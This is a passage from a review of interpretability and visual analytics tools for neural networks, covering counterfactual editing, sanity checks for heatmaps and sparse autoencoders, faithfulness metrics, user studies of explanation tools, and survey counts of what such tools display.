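The tool sends each edited text to the model five times and records how often the answer passes a test the user has set, such as containing the name of a drug. KernelSHAP turns these results into a score for each piece, and the tool colours pieces red if they make the chosen answer more likely and blue if they make it less likely. A table below the scores lists the edited texts, which the user can group by whether selected pieces are present. This solves the problem of the third model above, because the groups show whether the model needs both pieces or only one.

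Cheng and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical trainee doctor who gives GPT-3.5 an exam question about a pregnant woman with a urinary infection. The model usually chose the correct answer, nitrofurantoin, when the text included both "burning upon urination" and "at 22 weeks gestation", but 20 edited texts with both phrases scored below 0.5. Some of these low scores could be due to chance. A model that answers a text correctly 70% of the time will still be right at most twice in five attempts about 16% of the time.

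The trainee then changed 22 weeks to 38, when the drug is no longer suitable, and the model usually stopped recommending it. This edit directly tests whether the model uses the stage of pregnancy, but GPT-3.5 is an old model, so the result doesn't tell us much about current ones.

The tool's evaluation had three parts. The algorithm produced about 46 versions per sentence for 5,000 sentences from five fields, and a grammar checker found no new errors in 97.2% of the versions. Grammatical text can still be unnatural or lack information needed for the answer. Eight people with experience of language models used the tool to analyse an answer from GPT-3.5. They rated the tool 4.62 out of 5 for what-if questions but only 3.75 for explaining why the model gave its answer, and two had trouble interpreting the SHAP values. Six researchers also tried the tool and gave mostly positive comments in interviews.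 Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test the tool in real debugging or decision-making.

A simpler method is to ask a language model for its own counterfactuals. *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (2025) tested this with seven models. Most could write an edited input, but the edit often failed to change the same model's prediction as intended, especially on mathematics problems. A tool can catch such failures by running the model on every suggested edit.

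### Randomisation checks and the replies

In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues proposed two checks for heatmaps. The first replaces a trained network's weights with random ones, starting at the output layer and working down, and compares the heatmaps before and after. The second trains a network on randomly shuffled labels until it has memorised more than 95% of them, then compares its heatmaps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. If the heatmaps hardly differ in either check, the method is insensitive to what the model has learned and can't help debug the model.

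Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed, but guided backpropagation and its combination with Grad-CAM failed. The heatmaps from the two failing methods resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines objects without a trained model. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had random weights, but the signs of the pixel values were scrambled almost at once. A tool that colours pixels only by absolute value would hide the change in signs.

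Two replies questioned these conclusions. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argued that the tasks could explain the failures. A handwritten digit is the only object in its image, so a trained and a random network may both highlight it. They therefore built new tasks, including one that used pairs of photographs and let only one photograph in each pair determine the label. Guided backpropagation passed on this task because it highlighted the relevant photograph for the trained network and both photographs for the random one.

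Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, objected to using the check to rank methods. Pure noise gets an excellent score because two noisy heatmaps never look alike. Randomizing the upper layers also leaves the lower layers intact. If the lower layers do not respond to grass, a faithful heatmap should leave the grass blank before and after randomization, but the check penalises this similarity. In their experiments, the researchers also blurred the highlighted regions and measured the effect on the prediction. Guided backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (the method in VisLRPDesigner) clearly beat plain gradients on this test, despite doing poorly on the randomization check.

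Researchers have since revised the check. A version in *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) measures how much more complex the heatmap becomes when all weights are random:

score = (complexity with random weights − complexity with trained weights) / complexity with trained weights

A method that always produces noise would score about 0, so this version removes the advantage Binder and colleagues found. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of such measures, describes another revision that averages the results over noisy copies of the input. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) still uses the original check, but only as an additional diagnostic.

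### Random baselines for sparse autoencoders

The same idea has produced uncomfortable results for the kind of features that ConceptViz displays. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on language models with random weights. They had a language model write an explanation for each sampled feature, then tested how well the explanation predicted which words activated it. In the larger models, the scores were similar for trained and random weights.

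The features did differ in later layers, where those in the trained models depended less on single words, while those in the random models stayed tied to one or a few words. A good score therefore shows that a feature follows a recognisable pattern, which may come from the text rather than from anything the model learned.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, first used artificial activations built from 3,200 known features. In the more realistic of two settings, four kinds of autoencoder reconstructed the activations fairly well, explaining 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features. The fourth recovered 43%. The researchers then trained autoencoders on real language models while keeping some components random or close to their random starting values:

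| Measure | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Quality of explanations | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Match with known concepts | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Targeted editing of the model | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The last row applies to the steering step in ConceptViz. If adding a feature's direction produces more text about plants, the direction affects the output. But the user should also try other features and random directions of the same size, to see whether the effect is specific to that feature.

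*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared SHAP scores for 116 such features with the measured effects of steering them. The scores correlated only weakly with how much a feature mattered (0.26 to 0.28), so they were a weak guide to which features to examine. Their correlation with the direction of a feature's effect was near zero, so they could not be used to predict whether it would push the output up or down.

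### Why a clear heatmap can be wrong

A heatmap that neatly outlines the object may reflect the image rather than the model, though people tend to trust it. *Feature salience* (2026) reports that attribution methods favour structures that stand out visually over those that are informative for the task. Structures that stand out are often also informative, such as an artificial lesion in a medical scan, so a method can appear to work only because it highlights what stands out.

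A compact heatmap can also leave out evidence that the model uses. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) compares compact heatmaps around the fingers with broader ones that cover the whole hand. When the researchers kept only the compact region, the network's confidence fell by 97.4% on average. The network apparently relied on the whole hand, so the broader map was more faithful. However, a smaller region gives any network less information, so a fair comparison should keep regions of equal area.

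Deletion, the usual test of this kind, removes the highest-scoring parts of the image first and plots the model's confidence as more of the image disappears. If the heatmap is faithful, confidence should fall quickly. Insertion does the reverse, starting with an empty image and restoring the highest-scoring parts first.

The result depends on what replaces the deleted parts. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, tested seven heatmap methods on a transformer that classifies breast scans. They either painted patches black or used attention masking, which makes the transformer ignore a patch altogether. These are some of the average confidences during deletion, where lower is better:

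| Order of deletion | Black patches | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.417 |

With black patches, every method looks about as bad as random deletion, probably because the damaged images are so unlike the training data that the model's confidence collapses whichever region is covered. With attention masking, all three methods clearly beat random deletion. The model was right on only 57% of the test scans, and the ranking might differ for a more accurate model. In the scans with a malignant lesion, most of the heatmaps highlighted the lesion, yet their scores differed substantially, which a doctor judging them by eye would have missed.

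Faithfulness scores also depend on the order of deletion. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) reports that some methods score well when researchers delete the most important parts first but badly when they delete the least important first. A single faithfulness score is therefore weak evidence for a method. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends reporting a randomisation check together with measures of faithfulness and stability.

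### Deleting a region and rerunning the model

An interactive tool lets the user test the explanation of a single prediction, regardless of how well the explanation method scores on average. Suppose an animal classifier gives a photograph a 0.80 probability of showing a fox, and the heatmap highlights the snow. Covering the snow only lowers the probability to 0.78, while covering the fox's ears lowers it to 0.35, so the heatmap is misleading for this photograph.

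The test is more reliable if the user also covers another region of the same size for comparison, and tries more than one filling, such as a blur and a patch of grass, in case the model reacts to the filling itself. Covering two regions together also helps. If either the ears or the tail is enough for the model to recognise a fox, covering them one at a time changes little and makes both look unimportant. Running the same edited photographs through several checkpoints can show whether the explanation changed during training.

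For text, the equivalent is to edit the prompt. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) automated such experiments in *Would this change your answer?*. In one example, the language model Gemma-3-27B misread a short function with parameters named "max" and "min", giving the range of results as 2 to 9 instead of 2 to 11 in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30. This is strong evidence that the names caused the mistake, but it does not show how the model processed them.

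Karvonen and colleagues also tested whether explanations of activations help to predict the results of such edits. Another AI model read the original conversation and a proposed edit, then estimated whether the edit would change the behaviour. Neither sparse autoencoder features nor two other methods that describe activations in words improved its predictions. The descriptions usually mentioned both the edited concept and the behaviour, but almost never stated that one caused the other. The predictor could read activations but not change them, so the result does not apply to steering.

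*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes attribution as useful for triage and debugging but insufficient for explaining a model's internal computation. In a visual tool, a user can therefore choose which region to delete first from a heatmap, then rerun the model to see whether the prediction depended on that region.

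## Case studies and user experiments

People can draw the wrong conclusion even from a faithful explanation, so researchers have to study a visual tool's users to find out whether it helps them understand or improve a model. Most of the available studies are small, and for many tools the only evidence is a demonstration by the developers.

### Evaluation designs

Suppose a team has built a tool for the animal classifier and wants to know whether it helps engineers discover that snow causes errors. The team could choose between five designs:

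| Design | What happens | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage scenario | The developers work through an example themselves | The tool can lead to the finding | Whether anyone else would get there |
| Case study with experts | Specialists use the tool on a realistic problem | The tool can help with such a problem | Whether they would have solved it anyway |
| Feedback session | People try the tool, think aloud and comment | Confusing or missing features | Whether their conclusions about the model are right |
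| Controlled experiment | People do the same tasks with different tools, and chance decides who uses which, or in what order | How much the tool changes speed or accuracy | Whether the result holds for other tasks and users |
| Observation at work | Researchers watch or log people doing their ordinary jobs | Whether people use the tool, and for what | What would have happened without it |

The active learning study with ConfusionFlow was a case study with experts. It showed that the tool can reveal differences between labelling strategies, but it did not show how long the researchers would have taken to find those differences with ordinary confusion matrices.

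### Evaluations of 67 systems

La Rosa and colleagues recorded how researchers had evaluated each of the 67 systems in their survey:

| Evaluation | Systems |
|---|---|
| Usage scenario | 31 |
| Case study with experts | 24 |
| User study with descriptive feedback | 16 |
| Case study with feedback | 11 |
| Quantitative user study | 5 |

The numbers add up to 87 because a system can appear in more than one row. Two systems, for example, had both a quantitative user study and a case study with feedback. A usage scenario was the only evaluation for 24 systems, or 36% (not the same 24 that had a case study). The other 43 systems account for the remaining 63 entries, about one and a half each. The figures are slightly inconsistent, since the survey also mentions five systems that combined a usage scenario with another evaluation, which would make 29 scenarios rather than 31.

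Even the five quantitative studies may not have measured understanding. A study is quantitative under the survey's definition if participants use the system and answer a questionnaire, and the researchers report the results as numbers, so an average satisfaction rating would qualify. All five studies concerned feature attribution or learned features, and one tested VisLRPDesigner, the tool for image heatmaps.

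The survey leaves out performance tools, as well as teaching tools that use simplified simulations. Researchers have run controlled comparisons of both kinds, so the count of five understates the number of experiments on visual tools for machine learning in general.

*Explanation User Interfaces* (Cappuccio, Esposito and colleagues, 2025) reviews 146 papers on a broader range of interfaces. Controlled experiments and interviews were the most common methods, especially for non-experts and for specialists in fields such as medicine. AI experts took part in studies of task performance, usability and confidence, but hardly any studies of transparency included them. This gap matters for visual analytics because most of its tools for deep learning are meant for AI experts.

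### Squares against a confusion matrix

*Squares* (Ren, Amershi and colleagues) reports a controlled study that compared a new display with the confusion matrix. Practitioners assessed classifier performance faster and more accurately with the new display.

Squares gives each class its own axis and draws a small box for each item, placed according to the model's confidence. For instance, outlined boxes to the left of the fox axis would be foxes that the model labelled as something else. The user can open any box to see the item, or merge the boxes into strips or stacks when there are too many. Squares shows confident and doubtful predictions far apart, while a confusion matrix puts them in the same cell.

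The Squares study is better evidence than a usage scenario because it measured correct answers and compared Squares with a confusion matrix. But the size of the advantage must depend on the questions. A confusion matrix doesn't contain confidence scores or individual items, so any question about these favours Squares. Reading a model's performance correctly is also only the start of a diagnosis, since someone who sees at once that a model misses half the foxes may still not know why.

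The Squares experiment doesn't cover change over time. *Visual Analytics For Machine Learning* lists Squares among the tools for models that have already been trained. A similar experiment could test tools that show training over time. Half the participants would view a training record in ConfusionFlow, and the other half would view the same record as a confusion matrix with an epoch slider. Both groups would have to identify when the model began to confuse cars with trucks.

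Results for practitioners may not hold for people who only use a classifier. Beauxis-Aussalet, van Doorn and Hardman point out in *Supporting End-User Understanding of Classification Errors* that designers usually make error displays for experts. They designed simplified bar charts for end users and evaluated them with people at three levels of expertise.

### NeuroViz and six rival tools

NeuroViz is a teaching tool that animates the training of a small network. In each epoch, green pulses carry activations forward, red pulses carry error signals back, and a weight changes only after the error signal has reached its unit. Users can also read the equation for each unit. Sharma and Rawassizadeh (2026) compared NeuroViz with six other tools in a study of 31 graduate students in computer science and data science, all of whom had already studied neural networks.

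The students explored each tool for five to seven minutes, in random order and without set tasks. They then filled in questionnaires, including the System Usability Scale, a standard set of ten statements that gives a score from 0 to 100. Scores above 68 count as above average and scores above 80.3 as excellent.

| Tool | Usability (0–100) | Workload (1–5, lower is better) | Trust (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
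| NeuroViz | 80.97 | 1.68 | 4.20 |
| TensorFlow Playground | 77.82 | 1.75 | 3.93 |
| LLM Visualization | 67.18 | 2.11 | 3.85 |
| Transformer Explainer | 66.85 | 2.15 | 3.89 |
| CNN Explainer | 65.48 | 2.27 | 3.94 |
| GAN Lab | 64.92 | 2.19 | 3.82 |
| Netron | 59.76 | 2.38 | 3.63 |

NeuroViz's small lead in usability over TensorFlow Playground could easily be due to chance (p = 0.46). Sharma and Rawassizadeh report a significant lead over four of the other tools, but their test was stricter than necessary. Making six comparisons raises the risk of a false positive. To correct for this, they needed only to multiply each p-value by six or divide the 0.05 threshold by six, but they did both. With only one correction, NeuroViz also has a significant lead over CNN Explainer in usability, and a significantly lower workload than every tool except TensorFlow Playground.

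However, several of the rival tools were built for other purposes. Netron only draws a network's architecture, and Transformer Explainer shows how a trained model processes text. TensorFlow Playground is the closest rival because it also trains small networks live. Twelve students named it the most effective tool and ten named NeuroViz, while ten said they would use NeuroViz regularly and nine said the same of TensorFlow Playground. The paper also mentions a separate phase for evaluating LLM Visualization and Transformer Explainer, which is hard to reconcile with its description of a single session for all seven tools.

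### Felt transparency and measured understanding

Sharma and Rawassizadeh report that 73% of participants (19 of the 26 students who gave a clear answer) came to see neural networks as more transparent. The question was about the tools in general, so the figure is not specific to NeuroViz.

Students can find a tool easy, trust it and feel that it has made training transparent without understanding training any better. The study did not test whether this happened. A simple test would be to give students a weight of 0.5, a slope of 2 and a learning rate of 0.1, and ask what happens to the weight next. It falls to 0.5 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.3. Students who think that a positive slope makes the weight rise have misunderstood gradient descent. The researchers could measure how much each tool teaches by giving different groups different tools and asking such questions before and after the session.

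The study of ConceptViz has the same limitation. Ratings are still useful to developers because people abandon tools they find confusing. The NeuroViz students, for example, wanted to keep the network in view while changing its settings and asked for a short explanation of each setting.

### Data scientists and planted faults

One way to measure understanding is to plant faults in a dataset and count how many people find them. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues did this with 11 data scientists and machine learning researchers at a large technology company. Each participant received a dataset based on the 1994 US census, a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000, and either a SHAP package or a tool that displayed a generalized additive model (GAM). A GAM is a simpler kind of model whose prediction is a sum of separate curves, one for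 each feature.

The researchers included six problems that other data scientists had described in interviews:

| Problem | Participants who noticed it |
|---|---|
| The data are from 1994, so the model may not suit the present | 10 of 11 |
| Explanations of 20 errors are too few to show how to improve the model | 8 of 11 |
| Some missing ages had been filled in with the average, 38 | 4 of 11 |
| Education appeared twice, as two features | 3 of 11 |
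| Working hours were in arbitrary groups | 3 of 11 |
| The same employer appeared under three names | 1 of 11 |

Kaur and colleagues report that participants noticed an average of 2.5 problems each, even though any expression of confusion or suspicion counted as noticing. The problems in the top two rows raise this average considerably, and a data scientist could recognise both without reading a chart closely. Participants found an average of only one of the four faults in the features, yet they rated their confidence in their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

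The researchers had filled in missing ages as 38 for a tenth of the people with high incomes, so the predictions jumped at that age. One participant saw the jump and could not think of a reason for it, but still concluded that the explanation "clearly shows it... makes sense". Others trusted the tools because they were publicly available and popular.

A survey of 197 people with experience of machine learning followed. Some saw the real charts, while others saw charts with the labels rearranged so that the least important features appeared most important. The false charts made people less confident that the model was reasonable, which suggests that participants paid attention to the content. But which charts people saw made no significant difference to whether they thought the model was ready for deployment, and about two thirds of all participants gave it a favourable rating. People who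 used the GAM tool read the charts more accurately than those who used SHAP.

No group worked without a tool, so the study doesn't show that the charts made people worse at finding faults. People might have missed even more faults without the charts. The survey participants also faced no consequences for approving a bad model. Neither model was a deep network, and the charts weren't linked views like those in most of the tools discussed here.

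### Explanations and wrong advice

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, studied how explanations affect the decisions people make with AI recommendations. Their 1,626 participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. An AI recommended an answer to each question. The researchers chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people, so that each could catch the other's mistakes.

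The results for beer reviews were:

| Condition | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People alone | 82% |
| AI alone | 84% |
| People shown the AI's answer and its confidence | 89% |
| People also shown the words behind the AI's answer | 88% |

The AI's advice helped, but the highlighted words added no significant benefit. In the other two tasks, explanations also gave no significant benefit over the confidence score. For the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the recommended answer tended to improve accuracy when the AI was right and reduce it when the AI was wrong.

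Explanations can make people more likely to agree with an AI both when it is right and when it is wrong, and these effects can cancel out in overall accuracy. As a hypothetical example, suppose the AI is right on 42 of 50 reviews. With only the confidence score, a person gets 40 of those 42 right, along with 4 of the 8 that the AI gets wrong, for a total of 44. With explanations, the person agrees with the AI more often and gets 41 of the 42 and 3 of the 8 right. The total is still 44, but the person catches one fewer of the AI's mistakes.

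Bansal and colleagues tried to prevent this by also explaining the second most likely answer whenever the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their accuracy did not improve significantly. When experts wrote these explanations for the beer reviews, 70% of participants found the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only the confidence score, but this preference did not lead to better decisions.

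The experiment also corrected a misleading impression from earlier research of how well explanations work. In one earlier study, people recognised fake hotel reviews 51% of the time on their own and 75% with an AI that gave explanations, but the AI alone scored 87%. Bansal and colleagues list eight earlier studies, and people with an AI did not do better than the AI alone in any of them.

Unlike someone judging beer reviews, an engineer using a visual tool looks for patterns across many predictions and can often test an idea by editing an input or retraining the model. But the engineer faces a similar danger of accepting a plausible but wrong explanation, and this danger is greatest when the tool makes such tests difficult.

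Both studies are from 2020, and later work has not resolved the problem. Some LLM Analyzer users still had trouble with SHAP values. Yet Cappuccio and colleagues found in 2025 that designers tend to prefer SHAP for non-experts because its charts seem intuitive. The NeuroViz study treats a higher trust rating as a better result, as if more trust were always good. To test whether people trust a tool the right amount, researchers would also have to show them some faulty displays, as Kaur and colleagues did, and check whether their trust falls.

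### ActiVis at Facebook and other records of adoption

Facebook installed ActiVis on its internal platform for training models. To use it, a developer adds three function calls to a model's code, and a link to the display appears when training finishes. *ActiVis* (2017) describes a year of development, including design sessions with more than 15 engineers and data scientists.

Comments from feedback sessions changed the tool considerably. The first version showed the activations for only one input at a time, so users could not compare inputs. The second showed all the layers at once, which was overwhelming for models with close to a hundred operations. The final version begins with a diagram of the model and opens only the parts that the user selects.

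Three Facebook employees then tried the finished tool, ActiVis, in one-hour sessions with their own models and data. One of them, a data scientist, noticed that some units were never active and that texts with very different content produced similar activations. She decided to change the training settings, but the paper does not report whether this improved the model. The improvement it does describe comes from a separate usage scenario based on conversations with staff. In that scenario, a research scientist sees that many units are inactive, trains new models with different settings, such as fewer units, and finds that some of them perform better.

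The deployment shows that the tool could handle a large company's models and data, but not how many engineers used it regularly or whether their models improved. The team planned a long-term study of the tool's effect on Facebook's work. Useful measures would include how many people return to the tool after a month, how often a session leads to a change in a model, and how often that change improves results on new data.

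Professionals' interest in a system is another weak sign of its value. *Gamut* presents a visual analytics system that researchers used to study how professional data scientists interpret models. The participants asked to use the system in their own work, so they evidently thought it would be useful, but the request doesn't show that they went on to use it.

Many tools had little chance of being adopted. La Rosa and colleagues found source code for 23 of their 67 systems and only a demonstration for two more. To use any of the other 42, people would have had to ask the developers for it or rebuild it from the paper. Members of the survey team tried the 23 systems with code and found four difficult to use because of poor documentation. Even wide adoption would not show that a tool works. The SHAP package was already widely used when Kaur and colleagues tested it, and its popularity was one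 of the reasons people trusted charts they did not understand.

### Expert studies and comparison groups

A reasonable argument for expert studies is that real diagnosis is open-ended. An engineer whose model has failed doesn't know whether the cause is a bad label, a dead filter or a moved camera, and a tool is useful partly because it suggests where to look. A short experiment with a fixed question doesn't test this. Students and crowd workers are easier to recruit than deep learning engineers, but they may not notice what an engineer would. Bansal and colleagues themselves warn that simpler substitute tasks, such as guessing a model's prediction, can mislead researchers about how well people make decisions with the model's help.

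It is also hard to find enough experts for an experiment; the Facebook sessions had three participants in total. Suppose 40% of engineers can find a certain fault with their usual methods and 70% can find it with a new tool. An experiment would need about 42 engineers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this large difference at the usual significance level of 0.05.

Evaluating a tool requires a comparison, even when its case studies use realistic problems. When an expert uses a tool and finds a fault in a model, there are at least three possible explanations: the tool revealed the fault, the expert would have found it anyway, or an hour of concentrated attention to the model would have been enough with any tool. Case studies cannot show which explanation is correct.

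Retraining experiments provide only part of the missing evidence. Balancing the training data in the RNNVis study improved accuracy, and better timing of random actions improved the DQNViz agent's play. These experiments compare two models or two rules, so they test whether the repair worked. Testing whether the display was necessary to find the repair requires comparing people with and without the display.

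Researchers can compare a new tool with ordinary methods while keeping much of the realism of an expert study. They could prepare several models with different hidden faults and randomly assign each engineer half of them to examine with the tool and half with a notebook and ordinary charts. Since each engineer serves as their own comparison, the study would need fewer people than one with separate groups. The engineers could investigate however they liked, and the researchers would count the faults they found and the false alarms they raised, and measure the accuracy of the models they repaired. Counting false alarms matters because engineers would also find more faults if the tool made them suspicious of everything.

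Such measurements are feasible. *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (2020) cites earlier research in which people who better understood how a system behaved also became better at debugging it. Real faults can be stranger than any that researchers think to plant, but researchers know the right answer for the faults they plant.

### Agreement and conflict between experts and experiments

Expert reports and experiments both indicate that people benefit from seeing individual items next to the summary. Engineers at Facebook already kept their own collections of test cases, such as the sentence "Let's take a cab", which a model should recognise as a request for transport. They liked being able to compare these with whole classes of inputs. Squares, which also combines individual items with class-level results, did better than a matrix that shows only counts.

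User studies have found that charts need explanation. Most of the 11 data scientists whom Kaur and colleagues observed found the chart values confusing, even though they had a printed tutorial. The students in the NeuroViz study asked for more guidance in all the tools, and one said that a newcomer might not understand what was going on.

Participants' enthusiasm counts in a tool's favour in a feedback session, but in the study with planted faults, excitement about the charts was part of the problem because people accepted them without questioning them. Participants' comments are therefore good evidence of whether a tool fits their work and what it lacks, but poor evidence of whether they have understood the model.

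In the survey by Kaur and colleagues, more experienced data scientists were less willing to deploy a model whose explanations made no sense, so studies of students and crowd workers may exaggerate how easily a chart would mislead a specialist. But the 11 people who missed most of the planted faults also worked in machine learning, so a specialist's answers still need checking, even when the specialist is confident.

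## Research questions raised by the surveys and progress on them

The main question in Alicioglu and Sun's 2022 survey is how visual analytics can help people interpret neural networks through explanation methods. The survey also lists four needs: tools that can handle larger models and datasets, ways to manipulate data, attention to bias in how data are represented, and real-time displays that work for networks in general. Researchers have made some progress on all of these. Much of the evidence comes from counts of published papers, which show what people have built but not how well it works.

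### Explanation methods in the tools

Many visual tools now include explanation methods. Of the 67 systems that La Rosa and colleagues reviewed, 40 show feature attribution, 22 show learned features, 8 show counterfactuals and 7 show similar examples, with some offering several kinds. Alicioglu and Sun had found little work of this sort, but they defined explanation methods more narrowly.

The systems often used old explanation methods, and only five of the 67 included recent, popular ones such as SHAP, Grad-CAM or LIME. One reason may be that 170 of the 234 authors came from visual analytics, and only 23 had published at least two papers on explainable AI. Later visual tools, such as ConceptViz and LLM Analyzer, do use newer methods. It is still unclear whether visual tools help users understand models more accurately, because tests of the explanation methods have given mixed results and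 few user studies measure understanding.

Most of the systems are also for specialists. La Rosa and colleagues assigned each system to the least expert group that could fully understand it. They assigned 27 to people who design networks, 30 to people who train existing designs, and 10 to end users. All 10 systems for end users use feature attribution, and none explains learned features or general model behaviour.

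### What the displays show

In March 2026, Wu and colleagues published a count of what visual tools show about models. They worked in four stages:

1. They collected 1,052 papers, from the visual analytics conference VAST for 2010 to 2020 and from all of IEEE VIS, which absorbed it, for 2021 to 2024. A keyword filter left 514.
2. Two language models judged each title and abstract, with six similar papers that people had already labelled as examples. Wu and colleagues kept the 136 papers that both models accepted.
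3. A language model chose up to three relevant figures from each paper. Eight papers had none, so 128 papers and 331 figures remained.
4. People labelled the figures from 46 of these papers, and a language model labelled the rest.

| What the papers show or use | Share of 128 papers |
|---|---|
| The model's outputs | 93.8% |
| Categories, such as class labels | 78.9% |
| Performance evaluation as the purpose | 69.5% |
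| Statistical charts | 68.8% |
| Input data | 58.6% |

Displays of change over time are a minority. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the extra effort of measuring a changing model.

In a test on 68 hand-labelled papers, 31 of the 33 that both language models accepted were relevant. The figure stage chose 78 figures, 5 of them wrongly, and missed 32 of the 105 relevant ones. When labelling which part of the model a figure shows, the language model got 16 of 122 labels wrong and missed 22 of 128 correct ones. Errors of this size are too small to overturn a result of 93.8%, but they matter more for rare categories. The limit of three figures may also have lowered the count for time, because the selection favoured overviews, performance and internal mechanisms, so a paper's training timeline could be left out in favour of an overview of the tool.

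A second count supports this. It comes from Xing and colleagues' July 2026 study of how people put knowledge into machine learning through visual tools. Of the 118 tools for developing models that they looked at, 95 show data from evaluation and only 27 show data from training. People did the coding this time, but the papers again came from IEEE VIS, so the two samples overlap.

La Rosa and colleagues' sample can't show how common temporal displays are, because they excluded tools that only monitor performance, many of which plot change over epochs. The proportion might also differ in other venues. The broader collection by Kucher and Kerren (2024) grew from 200 techniques in 2020 to 542.

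### The reported decline in work on mechanisms

Wu and colleagues report that displays of model structure, weights and temporary internal states became more common after 2017, and that work on deeper mechanisms has recently declined. These two trends are compatible, but the evidence for the decline is weaker than their account suggests.

The surveys identified only 11 to 16 papers a year after 2016, so even a large change between two years could be due to chance. Suppose 6 of 14 papers showed internal states in one year and 3 of 14 in a later year. The share would fall from 43% to 21%, but a difference at least this large in either direction would occur about 42% of the time even if the underlying share had not changed. Pooling several years would give a more reliable test for change.

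The pool of papers is wider from 2021 on, and if the added papers were less concerned with mechanisms, the share would fall even if visual analytics researchers had kept their interests. The paper's discussion also lists the relation between inputs and outputs among the declining topics, but according to its results, that topic kept a visible share in later years.

Some of the work may have moved outside visualisation. Most research on sparse autoencoders, for example, comes from other fields, and Wu and colleagues did not cover machine learning conferences. A decline at one conference is therefore plausible, but it would not mean that researchers in general have lost interest in how models work.

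Wu and colleagues also found that papers on internal states and model structure are disproportionately influential for their number. They measured influence by dividing each paper's citations by its age in years, counting the year of publication as one. A 2018 paper with 90 citations and a 2024 paper with 30 both score 10. This corrects for age only roughly, since new papers usually take a while to attract citations. It also doesn't measure whether a tool is useful.

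### Scale

A large network can overload the disk, the processor or the person looking at the screen. Better hardware helps with the first two. A 4K screen has about 8.3 million pixels, so even at one number per pixel it soon runs out of space:

| Record | Numbers to show | Screens needed |
|---|---|---|
| Confusion matrices for 10 classes at 100 checkpoints | 10,000 | Less than 1 |
| Confusion matrices for 1,000 classes at 100 checkpoints | 100 million | 12 |
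| 25 million weights at 100 checkpoints | 2.5 billion | About 300 |
| 70 billion weights at 100 checkpoints | 7 trillion | About 840,000 |

Users do not need to see every weight, but a tool needs a method for choosing what to omit. It can sample the recorded data, aggregate it or search it automatically for anomalies.

Random sampling takes little compute and gives fair estimates of common behaviour, but it misses rare faults. If a fault affects 10 of 50,000 test images, a random sample of 1,000 has an 18% chance of including any of them. Similarly, saving every tenth epoch gives a 10% chance of catching a failure that lasts a single epoch.

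Aggregation, such as Alicioglu and Sun's grouping of similar hidden units, covers everything but hides detail. If a tool shows only the average activation of a group of 50 equally active units and one of them stops activating, the average falls by only 2%.

An automatic search can examine the whole record and show only what looks unusual, as DeepTracker did with images whose classifications flipped between right and wrong. But with 1,000 classes and 100 epochs, there are 100,000 results to check, so a rule that wrongly flags 1% of normal results would produce about 1,000 false alarms. A user could easily miss 20 real faults among them. The search also finds only what its rule describes, so a rule for sudden jumps would miss a class that the network never learned, because the error rate for that class hardly changes.

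A tool can combine all three approaches by searching the full record, marking the alarms on an aggregated overview and adding a random sample of the results that the search did not flag. If the user checks 300 of these unflagged results and finds no fault, probably fewer than 1% of all unflagged results are faulty. No experiment seems to have compared the three approaches on the same training record.

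By 2026, tools could handle some large records. Blocks works with 1,000 classes, and ConceptViz ranks about 426,000 features, but each handles this scale for one kind of data. Following the internals of a large language model through a whole training run remains much harder.

### Changing the data and the model

Alicioglu and Sun also listed data manipulation as a need. Of the 67 systems La Rosa and colleagues surveyed, 37 only let the user explore what the tool has loaded, 20 let the user change an input, for instance by erasing part of an image, and 10 let the user change the model itself, for instance by switching off units. One of these 10, ProtoSteer, is unusual because it is meant for end users. Its network compares each input with stored representative examples, called prototypes, and the user can revise a prototype that represents its neighbours badly.

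La Rosa and colleagues count only six systems, including VisLRPDesigner and DRLIVE, as supporting verification as well as exploration. This count is strict, because erasing part of an image and rerunning the model is also a test, and elsewhere they say that the 20 systems with changeable inputs support hypothesis testing.

Xing and colleagues asked what people do with what they learn. They selected 184 IEEE VIS papers from 2016 to 2025, and six people coded them. Two coders independently labelled 41 papers and agreed on 94% of the labels.

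| What the paper reports | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| An action inside the tool | 111 | 60.3% |
| An action outside the tool, such as writing code | 23 | 12.5% |
| Only an action that users might take | 22 | 12.0% |
| No action | 28 | 15.2% |

Among the 118 tools for developing models, the most common action was adjusting hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate (39 tools). Users also changed features (28), selected samples (25) or edited data (20). Larger changes were rarer. About 15 papers reported a new architecture and about 10 a new training objective. Xing and colleagues say these 118 tools make up 80% of their collection of 184, but the correct share is 64%. The 80% probably includes 29 more tools that cover both development and deployment.

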